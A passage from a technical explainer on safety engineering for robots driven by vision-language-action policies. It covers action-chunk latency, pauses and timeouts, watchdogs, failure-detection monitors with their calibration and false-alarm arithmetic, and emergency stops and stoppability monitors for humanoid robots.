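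The factor of three includes a safety margin. *vla.simd* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) derives the minimum for robots that discard out-of-date actions, assuming that every call takes the same time. If the round trip lasts *d* steps, *H* − *d* of a chunk's *H* actions are still usable when it arrives. They have to last until the next chunk arrives, at least *d* steps later, so 2*d* ≤ *H*. In PickNik's example this would allow a round trip of 2.5 seconds, but the first call to take longer would leave the arm without actions.

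Some calls to the neural network will be slow, because the delay changes during a run. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) lists network jitter, GPU scheduling and the length of the command queue as reasons. Even a small overrun can make the robot pause visibly. In a real-robot experiment in *When to Switch* (2026), a call took 37 milliseconds longer than the remaining actions lasted, and the robot paused at most calls, for a total of 1.71 seconds after the first call. With longer chunks of actions, the remaining actions outlasted the call by at least 700 milliseconds and the pauses disappeared.

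If no value of *c* satisfies both rules, the engineer has to shorten the round trip, usually with a faster or closer graphics processor. Nguyen and colleagues measured 8.19 seconds per call for SmolVLA, a small VLA, on a Raspberry Pi 5 without a graphics processor. The 50 actions from each call last 1.7 seconds at 30 actions a second, so the arm would stand still most of the time. Increasing *dt* also raises the ceiling, but the arm then moves more slowly than in its training data. PickNik treats this as a last resort.

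### Pausing, failing the run and stopping safely

If the committed motion runs out before the next chunk arrives, ExecutePolicy brings the arm to rest and resumes as soon as the chunk arrives. Before version 10.2.0, a late chunk ended the run, according to the change log in PickNik's *10.2.1*.

Waiting for the network reduces task success much less than acting on old observations. *Homeward* (2026) compared the two in simulation with a delay of 0.25 seconds. Unmodified policies lost 15 to 48 percentage points of success when they acted on observations that old, because the new chunk of actions repeated motion the robot had already executed. Policies with the paper's image correction lost 38 to 70 points. When the robot instead held still during each computation, the success of the corrected policies changed by less than 4 points.

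Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar loss in 400 simulated trials per setting. SmolVLA's success rate fell from about 61% without delay to 10–12% with a delay of 20 steps. Adding a small network that corrected every action using the latest image kept the rate at about 58%. Engineers can therefore make a policy tolerate delay, but a robot running an unmodified policy does better to wait for its next actions.

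The pause is dangerous for people nearby. PickNik tells users to "never treat a pause as a safe state to approach", because the arm restarts without warning and only its joint limits bound how fast it moves. The chunk that ends the pause may also be based on images that are several seconds old. If a technician sees the arm standing still and reaches in to straighten the housing, the arm can resume with a plan made before the hand was there. The collision check helps only if the hand is in the planning scene. If the arm pauses while pressing on something with less than the force limit, it keeps pressing until the chunk arrives or the run fails.

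The run fails when a call exceeds a timeout, which is three seconds by default. PickNik's adapter waits up to nine seconds for the network, so with the default setting ExecutePolicy can time out while the adapter is still waiting. The first request of the next run then has to queue behind the abandoned call. PickNik therefore tells users of this adapter to set the timeout above nine seconds, and its example uses ten. With that setting, however, the arm may resume on images about nine seconds old, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than 14 metres in that time.

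An adapter must also report failures as errors. When ExecutePolicy receives a message that no more actions are coming, it ends the run as a success. If the adapter sent this message because the server was unreachable, the program's next step might open the gripper while the housing was still above the bench.

PickNik points out that these timeouts limit how long a call may wait, not how quickly the arm stops. If the server crashes just after delivering a chunk, the arm in the example can keep moving for up to about 1.9 seconds before it pauses. An integrator can't calculate a separation distance from that. PickNik's *ros2_control in MoveIt Pro*, which covers version 9, describes the company's package as not safety-rated and states that it has no software emergency stop. The on-screen stop button takes effect only when the task program next updates. A safety-rated stop has to come from separate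 hardware.

| | Pause | Failed run | Safety-rated stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | committed motion runs out | call fails or exceeds the timeout | button, scanner or exceeded limit |
| Deadline | none; up to 1.9 s of motion may remain in the example | 3 s by default, 10 s in the example | the stopping time behind the separation distance |
| End state | at rest under power, still pressing on anything it touches | at rest after braking | power off, or monitored standstill |
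| Restart authority | nobody; the arm resumes by itself | a person, or a retry step in the program | depends on the layout; often a person after a reset |
| Record | one warning, then the number of pauses and their total length | reason for the failure, in a log on the robot's computer | whatever the integrator has set up |

If the robot's driver responds to a safety-rated protective stop by switching off MoveIt Pro's controller mid-motion, the controller aborts the motion immediately, without its usual braking. The last target position stays on the interface, and PickNik leaves it to the driver and the safety hardware to bring the arm to a safe state.

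### Why each layer needs its own timer

Software that keeps the robot's movements smooth can also prevent the layers below from detecting that the network has stopped producing actions. *Pixel* (2026) presents a mobile robot with arms in which one loop sends targets to the controller at a steady rate while the network computes in the background. If the actions run out, the loop keeps sending a target that holds the robot in place. The controller therefore gets its commands on time even if the network stopped responding a minute ago, and a timer that checks for those commands would never trip.

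When the neural network is working but the cable to the arm is bad, the watchdog needs a much faster timer. Franka Robotics makes arms that accept commands from an external computer 1,000 times a second. Its *Minimum system and network requirements* sets a limit of one millisecond for the communication round trip, the external computation and the arm's own processing together. If a command misses the limit, the arm drops it and fills the gap, either by continuing the motion at the same acceleration or by repeating the last torque. After 20 misses in a row, the arm stops.

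At one metre per second, the arm covers about 2 centimetres in those 20 milliseconds. If it waited three seconds, as ExecutePolicy does, it would cover about 3 metres by guesswork. But a 20-millisecond timer on a VLA would trip at every call. Each timer has to suit the normal timing of the signal it monitors.

Lost commands can stop the arm before the twentieth miss. Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* explains that a gap between commands can make their values jump, and the arm then reports a discontinuity. An engineer who reads only the error message might blame the policy for a fault in the network connection.

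MoveIt Pro has timers between these two extremes. Its velocity controllers, which follow a continuous stream of commands, brake if no command arrives for 0.2 seconds. The trajectory controller under ExecutePolicy has no such timer because it already holds a trajectory that ends with the robot at rest. All these controllers run inside one real-time loop, so if the loop stalls, their checks stop too. PickNik leaves detecting that fault to the hardware and the surrounding system. An arm with a rule like Franka's would still trigger a stop after 20 milliseconds without commands, because its timer runs in the robot itself, not on the stalled computer.

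A policy's inputs need timers too. In *VeloLoop* (2026), the robot holds its position if it has no plan, if a camera image is too old, or if the arm lags behind its target. ExecutePolicy waits up to five seconds for the first image from each camera before it starts. But a wrong connection setting can prevent it from receiving new joint positions, and it then uses the positions from the start of the run. The policy still produces plans on time, but they are based on a posture the arm is no longer in. A timer on the age of the joint readings would detect this fault.

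### What to clear before the arm moves again

Suppose the gripper closes beside the housing and catches nothing. The queue still contains the actions for lifting and carrying. If the robot resumes after a stop without clearing them, it will perform them as if it held the housing.

*Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis on robots that get their actions from a distant server, proposes a method called Failure-Aware Recovery. It detects an empty grasp or a slip by comparing the gripper commands in the queue with the gripper's motor load and position. The software then empties the queue, performs a short recovery motion, refreshes the server's context and requests a new chunk of actions from the new position.

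In tests with a scripted disturbance that forced empty grasps, the success rate rose from 32% to 100% for π0.5, a successor of π0, and from 40% to 82% for SmolVLA. However, the disturbance produced exactly the kind of failure that the method detects. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of clearing the queue from that of the recovery motion and the second attempt.

Even if the queue is empty after a stop, the answer to an earlier request may still arrive, so the client in *ChunkVLA-AM* rejects stale chunks and any command that arrives after an emergency-stop flag. Gao and colleagues call for timestamps, queues of limited length, a way to cancel requests and rules for handling expired results. They also warn that a longer queue tolerates more delay but can prolong outdated behaviour.

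With real-time chunking, if the software returns the rest of the old chunk to the policy after a stop, the new chunk will tend to continue the old plan. ExecutePolicy avoids this by starting each run without those leftover actions and telling the server to clear its stored state. When someone halts a run, it also discards results that arrive late.

After only a pause, however, ExecutePolicy uses the late chunk. The robot in *FOMI* (2026), a study of teaching robots through force feedback, follows a stricter rule. It executes 20 actions a second and continues with three actions from the old chunk while the network computes a new one, normally in about 120 milliseconds. If the new chunk isn't ready by the deadline for switching, the system returns to synchronous planning.

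ExecutePolicy's users can get part of this protection by shortening the timeout, because the timeout also limits how old the images can be when the arm resumes. With a fast local policy and a one-second timeout, the images would be at most about a second old. But a single slow call would then end the run, and the warm-up call, usually the slowest, would have to meet the same limit.

### Policies that fail without being late

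A watchdog detects when a policy stops responding, but a policy can fail while still answering every call on time. *FoRe* (2026) describes how this happens after a failed grasp, when the robot's joint readings resemble those of a robot carrying an object and may prompt the policy to continue with the transport. The arm then moves its empty gripper to the bench and opens it there. This may not trip any of ExecutePolicy's four checks, because the movement itself is normal.

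ExecutePolicy stops after a set number of actions and reports success wherever the housing is, because it doesn't measure whether the task has succeeded. PickNik recommends running a separate test alongside it, such as checking the object's position or asking a vision-language model about the camera image.

Some researchers also use "watchdog" for such tests. In *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026), a component called Watchdog detects empty grasps from the gripper's effort and how far it has closed. The robot retries once by default and then asks a person for clarification. This component is really a failure monitor, since it checks the result of a grasp and would respond even if every chunk had arrived on time.

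## Detecting that a policy is failing in time to stop it

An arm that smoothly carries the gearbox housing to the wrong bench trips neither the scanner nor the watchdog. A failure monitor is software that tries to catch such cases by estimating, during the task, whether the policy is failing. It has to raise the alarm early enough for the robot to respond, with few enough false alarms that the robot still gets its work done.

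### Speed violations barely predict failure

The simplest check compares each command with a speed limit. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that this is the most common safety mechanism in the code that runs VLAs on robots. Gupta tested whether speed violations predict task failure, using SafeContract, a program that monitors and limits a policy's actions without access to its neural network.

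All the tests took place in simulation. Two policies, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, pushed a block onto a target in 200 episodes each. A third, ACT, used a two-armed robot with 14 joints to transfer a cube in 50 episodes. Gupta ran these 450 episodes once without SafeContract's limits and once with them.

Gupta rated each measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To see what it means, pick one failed run and one successful run at random. AUROC is the probability that the failed run has the higher score, with ties counting half:

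AUROC = P(*S*_failed > *S*_successful) + ½ P(*S*_failed = *S*_successful)

A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. Gupta calculated the values below on subsets of 100 block-pushing runs and 50 cube runs. Jerk is how quickly acceleration changes, and the reversal rate is how often a joint's command changes direction.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
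|---|---|---|---|
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

For ACT, counting speed violations did about as well as chance. For Diffusion Policy, successful runs had slightly more violations than failed ones, which Gupta attributes to larger, more confident motions. The difference could also be chance, since the confidence interval for the 0.41 on jerk runs from 0.30 to 0.54. For VQ-BeT, speed violations did better than chance, at 0.69, so Gupta overstates the result in calling them non-predictive for all three policies. The reversal rate was still clearly better for all three policies.

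A speed limit is still worth having because it caps how hard the arm can hit something. SafeContract enforces its limits by cutting excessive commands back to the permitted range, and Gupta found no significant loss of success from this. The evidence for ACT is thin, however, because its success rate fell from 62% to 56% with only 50 runs per condition, so the true loss could be as large as 25 percentage points. Such limits can severely reduce performance. In an experiment described later, an action filter kept a robot from finishing any task.

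### Why failing policies often move smoothly

A policy learns from demonstrations, which are mostly smooth, and it tends to move smoothly even when it is heading for the wrong place. Diffusion Policy generates a trajectory by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in many small steps, which smooths both right and wrong trajectories. VQ-BeT assembles its motion from a fixed list of learned pieces, and the jumps between pieces make the motion rougher. Its average jerk was 2.7 times as high as Diffusion Policy's on the same task. ACT's motion is smooth within each chunk but can jump where two chunks meet. This is consistent with its middle position in the table, although ACT was tested on a different task.

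Gupta interprets frequent reversals as a sign that the policy is wavering instead of making progress. An arm that approaches the housing, backs off and approaches again would score high, but not one that carries the housing straight to the wrong bench. Gupta acknowledges that no monitor can detect such an error from the actions alone, because whether an action is right depends on the scene and the instruction.

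The study also doesn't show how early an alarm would come, because Gupta calculated each measure over a complete run. A policy that has lost the block may keep reversing direction until time runs out, so the reversals could come after the failure. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor at several points in a run. The monitor uses only the action chunks, measuring how much each new chunk differs from the previous one and how large its commands are. For OpenVLA on tasks absent from the monitor's training, the AUROC was 0.73 after a quarter of the run, 0.81 after half and 0.99 at the end, by which point any failure has usually already happened.

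None of Gupta's three policies takes instructions in words, and Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0. The advice to match the monitor to the type of policy is plausible for large VLAs, but the study doesn't show that it holds for them.

### Setting the alarm threshold from successful runs

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a robot needs one. Guessing is risky. Gupta found that a commonly used speed limit cut off a significant fraction of the expert's own actions. Conformal calibration replaces the guess with a rule based on successful runs:

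1. Collect *n* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Note the highest score that each run reached, since an alarm at any moment would have interrupted it.
3. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate α, such as 5%.
4. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest, calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − α), round up to a whole number *k*, and use the *k*-th score as the threshold.

With 50 runs and α = 5%, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th score, the second highest. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions among the other 50 scores. Two of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or about 3.9%.

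The rule needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5% false-alarm rate and 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer runs, *k* is larger than *n*, so no score in the list is high enough.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal task, for example when the gripper makes contact, so some monitors use a threshold that changes over time. The engineer calculates the average score *μ*ₜ of successful runs at each moment *t* and its usual spread *m*ₜ. For each remaining calibration run, the engineer then finds the largest value that (*s*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)/*m*ₜ reaches, where *s*ₜ is the run's score. Sorting these values gives a factor *q* as before, and the alarm goes off when *s*ₜ exceeds *μ*ₜ + *q m*ₜ. Setting each moment's threshold independently at 5% would produce far more false alarms, because a run has hundreds of moments at which its score could exceed the threshold.

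The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* that a guarantee on detecting failures would also need failed runs. The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so the threshold from any one set can do worse.

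The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the new run must be statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. A different housing, a moved camera, new lighting or a retrained policy can break this condition. Mahato and Ren (2026) give the same warning about changed conditions in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. Engineers have to recalibrate the monitor after each policy update.

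Without recalibration, a monitor can perform poorly on a new robot. Huang and colleagues trained monitors and set thresholds on a simulated Franka arm, then applied them to recordings of a real Unitree humanoid picking up a pear and a milk carton. ActProbe judged 6 of 12 runs correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, while SAFE, a monitor described below, got 2 and 3 right. Random guessing would get 6 of 12 right on average, though Huang and colleagues present the transfer as successful because ActProbe beat its rivals.

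### Monitors that read internal features, predicted consequences or changes of plan

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, detect failures from the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. They found that these numbers look similar in failing runs even when the tasks differ. They trained a small network, also called SAFE, to turn the numbers into a failure score, using successful and failed runs labelled only by outcome. In simulation, the simpler of its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones. It adds less than a millisecond to each computation, but it needs access to the policy's internals, which a vendor may not provide. Gu and colleagues also calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks but applied it to new ones, where exchangeability no longer holds.

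*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector and a predictor. The detector scores the current camera images. The predictor takes those images and the chunk of actions the policy has just proposed, and estimates how the scene would look to the detector after the first few actions, usually ten. The detector's scoring function then rates this predicted scene. Either part can raise the alarm, so ReAP can flag a chunk before the robot executes it. In one set of 75 failed OpenVLA runs, only the predictor caught 17 failures, only the detector caught 4, and both caught 41. Combining them also produces more false alarms. If each part has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate can reach 2α.

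Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for two types of failure separately. Each time the policy computes its next actions, Sentinel samples many chunks and measures how far they differ from the previous set over the moments that both sets cover. It uses many samples because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and a single sample could switch between them at random. Sentinel adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold.

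The consistency check catches erratic behaviour but misses a policy that sticks to a wrong plan. To catch these failures, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check, from video of the run so far, whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) keeps this division of failures into two types.

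On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Its average detection time was 9.6 seconds into the run. With only 10 calibration runs, even a threshold set at the highest score can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, longer than its listed detection time of 12.9 seconds, so the listed times presumably exclude this delay. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

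These results come from different robots and tasks, but Liu and colleagues also tested several monitors on the same simulated runs. The table gives averages over five threshold settings, with α from 5% to 25%. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the detection rates and balanced accuracies they report, and the times assume failed runs of 535 steps.

| Monitor | Policy | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average first alarm in detected failures |
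|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | OpenVLA | 49% | 12% | 27 steps after the failure began |
| ReAP | OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 43 steps before |
| SAFE | π0 | 84% | 11% | 10 steps after |
| ReAP | π0 | 78% | 5% | 24 steps before |
| Sentinel's consistency check | π0 | 94% | 78% | 41 steps before |

At 20 steps a second, ReAP's warnings came 1 to 2 seconds before the failure began. A vision-language model estimated when each failure began, so these times are approximate. The consistency check gave early warnings mainly because it raised an alarm in most runs, including successful ones. It had worked much better on the diffusion policies of 2024, which supports Gupta's advice to match the monitor to the policy.

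ReAP's developers ran this comparison themselves, and it shows no clear winner. On π0, SAFE caught more failures than ReAP, but later and with more false alarms. ReAP lost most of its lead with OpenVLA on tasks left out of training. The average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm fell from 77% to 68% for ReAP and from 69% to 65% for SAFE. Guessing would give 50%.

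Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP live on a two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. The same average was between 71% and 90%. But the software only recorded the alarms and let the robot carry on, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

### An AUROC of 0.97 and three warnings per run

Mahato and Ren's study from June 2026 shows that a detector with a good AUROC can still be far from usable as an alarm. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the activity in one layer of the network, to separate the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps.

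Within failed runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, measured in hindsight. The test was also easy in that the runs for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the camera image shook instead of being partly covered, the AUROC was 0.689. Even in the easier test, the average precision was only 0.35. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls when the event is rare, as the steps just before a failure are.

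Mahato and Ren then set a threshold and applied the probe to runs with undisturbed images, where it raised 3.32 warnings per run. Much of this comes from how they set the threshold. They placed it at the 95th percentile of individual steps, so 5% of the steps in normal runs exceeded it by construction, which is bound to produce warnings in a run of several hundred steps. Calibrating on the highest score of each successful run would have produced fewer warnings but missed more failures. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43% of undisturbed runs even without the monitor.

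### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

In research tests, a third or half of the runs often fail. A robot in production has to fail much less often, so if the detector's error rates stay the same, any given alarm is more likely to be false.

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 episodes and 2% of them fail. The monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes.

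| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing episodes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Successful episodes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

If every alarm stops the robot, there are 18 true stops and 49 false ones, so only 27% of the stops are justified. In general, with a failure rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 40% of the episodes failed, 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. That share falls as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to find. For half of the alarms to be correct at a 2% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

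The share of alarms that are false depends on how often the policy fails. In ReAP's test of OpenVLA, which had 75 failed and 75 successful runs, the detection rates correspond to about 61 true and 20 false alarms. At the same rates, 1,000 episodes with 20 failures would produce 16 true and 267 false alarms. ReAP's rates for π0 would produce 16 true and 46 false alarms in those 1,000 episodes.

### Choosing between a full stop, a pause and a request for help

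With 49 false stops for 18 true ones, stopping is worthwhile only if preventing a failure avoids more than 2.7 times the loss caused by a false stop. This assumes that every true alarm comes early enough to prevent the failure.

If a person needed ten minutes to restart the robot after each full stop, the false stops alone would take more than eight hours per 1,000 episodes. Pausing for ten seconds at each false alarm instead would take about eight minutes. For most alarms, then, the robot should pause first, and its next action should depend on a slower check. Suppose a vision-language model checks the video during the pause, confirming 90% of the real failures and clearing 90% of the false alarms. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, about 16 true and 5 false alarms remain. A full stop or a call to a person is then much easier to justify.

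A request for help works only if the robot pauses while it waits. A warning one or two seconds before the failure leaves enough time to stop the arm in the earlier example, which takes half a second to stop, but hardly enough for a person to look at a camera image and decide. Also, 67 requests per 1,000 episodes may be too many for an operator who watches several robots.

A pause can do harm because the arm keeps pressing on whatever it touches, as it does when a chunk arrives late, and a housing that is slipping out of the gripper keeps slipping. The engineer needs to choose a response to these situations in advance, such as backing off or lowering the load. A humanoid may need another monitor to estimate whether it can stop without falling.

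If the failure could injure someone, the case for stopping immediately is stronger, and many false stops may be acceptable. But a monitor that misses one failure in ten cannot replace the protective stop.

The record should contain the score, the threshold, the images and the policy version, so that engineers can tell true alarms from false ones. SafeContract, for example, logs the time, joint and size of each violation. Once alarms stop the robot, nobody can observe how the interrupted episode would have ended. A team can therefore first run the monitor silently under supervision, as Liu and colleagues did, and count the alarms in episodes that went on to succeed.

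## Emergency stops for humanoid robots, which fall if power is cut

A failure monitor can stop an arm on a fixed base at almost any moment because the brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the power is cut. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms and warns that a machine this heavy could trap whatever is underneath it.

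A humanoid therefore needs a fallback controller, which is defined in advance and takes over when someone presses the button. It brings the robot to a minimum risk condition, an end state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. The term comes from road vehicles, where the equivalent is a faulty automated car pulling over to the roadside.

### Why the moment of the stop decides whether it succeeds

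Suppose a humanoid is carrying the gearbox housing across the workshop. In a simple model of balance, the robot is a single mass on a weightless leg. To come to rest, it has to put its foot on a spot called the capture point, which lies ahead of the centre of mass by

*x* = *v* √(*h* / *g*)

where *v* is the forward speed, *h* the height of the centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* at 0.9 metres and a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the capture point is 9 centimetres ahead. If the foot on the ground reaches 12 centimetres ahead, the robot can stop where it is. At 0.5 metres per second the distance is 15 centimetres, and the robot has to take another step, for which it needs time and free floor.

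If the housing weighs 10 kilograms and a 66-kilogram robot holds it 40 centimetres in front, the combined centre of mass of robot and housing is about 5 centimetres further forward than the robot's alone. Unless the robot leans back to compensate, it can no longer stop in place even at the lower speed.

Prather and Keller list the capture point among the measures a future standard could use, but point out that most such measures describe only the present instant. A walking robot also needs a prediction of the next few movements. Stopping can also introduce new hazards, which most safety standards prohibit, because a humanoid may have to step sideways or swing an arm to keep its balance.

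People also have to stay further away. Prather and Keller give the example of a safety zone whose radius equals the robot's height, because the robot could topple in any direction. If the fallback controller needs two seconds (an assumed figure), a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. Adding 1.63 metres for the fall gives about 4.8 metres, before any allowances or the robot's own travel, compared with 0.8 metres for the arm in the earlier example.

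### The exception that lets an emergency stop leave the power on

The usual rule, quoted in a manual from the motor maker JVL, is that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Both end with the power off, so the rule doesn't let a robot keep the power it needs to stand.

But IEC 60204-1, which covers emergency stops in clause 9.2.3.4.2 of its current edition (IEC 2016), makes an exception for machines on which cutting the power would create an additional danger. According to an engineer in the forum thread *Safety Standard For Grippers in Robotics*, the standards discourage category 2 after someone presses the button, but it is appropriate if designers can justify that neither category 0 nor category 1 will work.

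A humanoid's maker can easily rule out category 0, but category 1 is harder to rule out because a robot that can sit or kneel before the power goes off may not fall. The exception therefore does not automatically apply to every humanoid, and each maker has to justify using it for its own design.

If the power stays on, a monitoring system also has to check that the robot is still standing safely. If a robot arm moves during a monitored standstill, the safety controller can cut its power as a last resort. The controller cannot safely do this with a standing humanoid, because the robot would fall.

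### How Agility Robotics changed the stop on Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company redesigned the stop on Digit, a humanoid that moves containers in factories and warehouses. Up to the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this introduced a new cause of falls. Digit stopped when it lost its network connection to the controller, which is safe for a robot arm but made Digit fall.

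The next design moved the safety controller on board as a safety PLC, an industrial computer for safety functions. It can intervene when Digit's main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Agility Robotics also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power goes off or when communication fails, and a pendant that lets the customer's staff intervene. The company announced on Business Wire in March 2025 that the safety PLC's functions meet PL d. The safety devices communicate through FailSafe over EtherCAT, a protocol for safety signals on an industrial network, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

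A category 1 stop ends with the power off, so Digit must first reach a posture it can hold without power. Agility Robotics does not specify this posture, how long the stop takes or how often it succeeds. The PL d rating doesn't measure how often the stop succeeds, because the computer can trigger it very reliably and Digit can still lose its balance on the way down.

The company did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. It intends the fifth generation to share a space with people at a safe distance and detect them with an onboard NVIDIA computer.

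Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility's chief product officer, said the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a robot, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. A lawsuit against the robot maker Figure AI also involves certification of the emergency stop.

### ISO 25785-1 is still a draft

Customers can't yet check a humanoid's emergency stop against a dedicated safety standard. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. BSI also notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't address industrial sites.

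ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO, it covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. A second part will cover integrating these robots into a workplace.

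The document was a working draft in June 2025. A year later it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the responsible committee had begun its consultation. It still needs a wider enquiry and formal approval. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the eventual standard as DIN EN ISO 25785-1.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside fences within 18 months and considers the standards far from ready, so makers may deploy the robots before the standards are finished. Researchers have not filled this gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer on standardisation.

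The new standard can't simply copy the PL and SIL grades, which rate how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour is a good measure for components but a poor one for balance. A robot whose parts all work can still fall because someone pressed the button mid-step. They would add a success rate for the behaviour itself, but in September 2025 there was no standard test to measure this.

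### Stoppability as a probability

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens proposed such a measure in March 2026. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the stoppability of a state *x* as

*V*(*x*) = P(the robot reaches the safe stance within time *T*max, with no failure on the way | the stop begins in state *x*)

A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint that goes past its limit. In the safe stance, called the minimum risk condition, the robot stands upright with both feet on the ground and its arms raised alongside its body. The engineer chooses a confidence level α, such as 95%, and calls a state *x* stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least α. A better fallback controller makes more states stoppable.

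Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a robot with 29 joints and changing contacts. Measuring it on the real robot would require putting the robot into thousands of awkward postures and letting some of the stops fail. Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate *V* from simulated stops, using a method they call PRISM:

1. Record several runs of the task and take states from them at regular intervals.
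2. Load each state into a simulator, start the fallback controller there, and label the state by whether the stop succeeded.
3. Train the network on these labels.
4. Test the network on a separate, fixed set of labelled states to find the regions where its errors are largest.
5. Record new runs, label many states in those regions and few elsewhere, and return to step 3.

The network can learn a probability even though each label is only a yes or a no. If stops succeed from eight of ten nearly identical states, its best estimate of the chance of a successful stop from such a state is 0.8.

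The uneven sampling in step 5 saves work because most states are easy to classify. For example, a robot walking across open floor can nearly always stop. The informative states are near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable, where a small difference in posture changes the outcome.

### What the monitor got right on the Unitree G1

The test robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. It took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and released it. The table compares PRISM with training on evenly spaced states. The last two columns show the share of states each monitor classified correctly.

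| Training data | Runs | Labelled states | Stoppable | Unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, even spacing | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even spacing | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, even spacing | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, even spacing | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

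In simulation, PRISM came close to the best result with 42% fewer labelled states. It caught many more unstoppable states than the 30-run version, which used about the same number of labels.

The advantage is less clear on the real robot. PRISM detected the most unstoppable states but also raised the most false alarms, and adjusting any monitor's threshold trades detections against false alarms. The average of the two percentages is 82% for PRISM and about 85% for both alternatives. Sun and colleagues consider PRISM's caution desirable because a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm. The test set was also small. It had five new runs of a task with one pick and one place, so the percentages are based on about ten separate encounters with the difficult parts.

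The team recorded the "real" states on the physical G1, then simulated the stops, as in training. During the recordings, an augmented-reality headset overlaid the virtual surroundings on the real robot, so collisions occurred only in the simulator. The figures therefore show how well the monitor predicts the outcomes of simulated stops from real postures. They do not measure how often a real stop would succeed.

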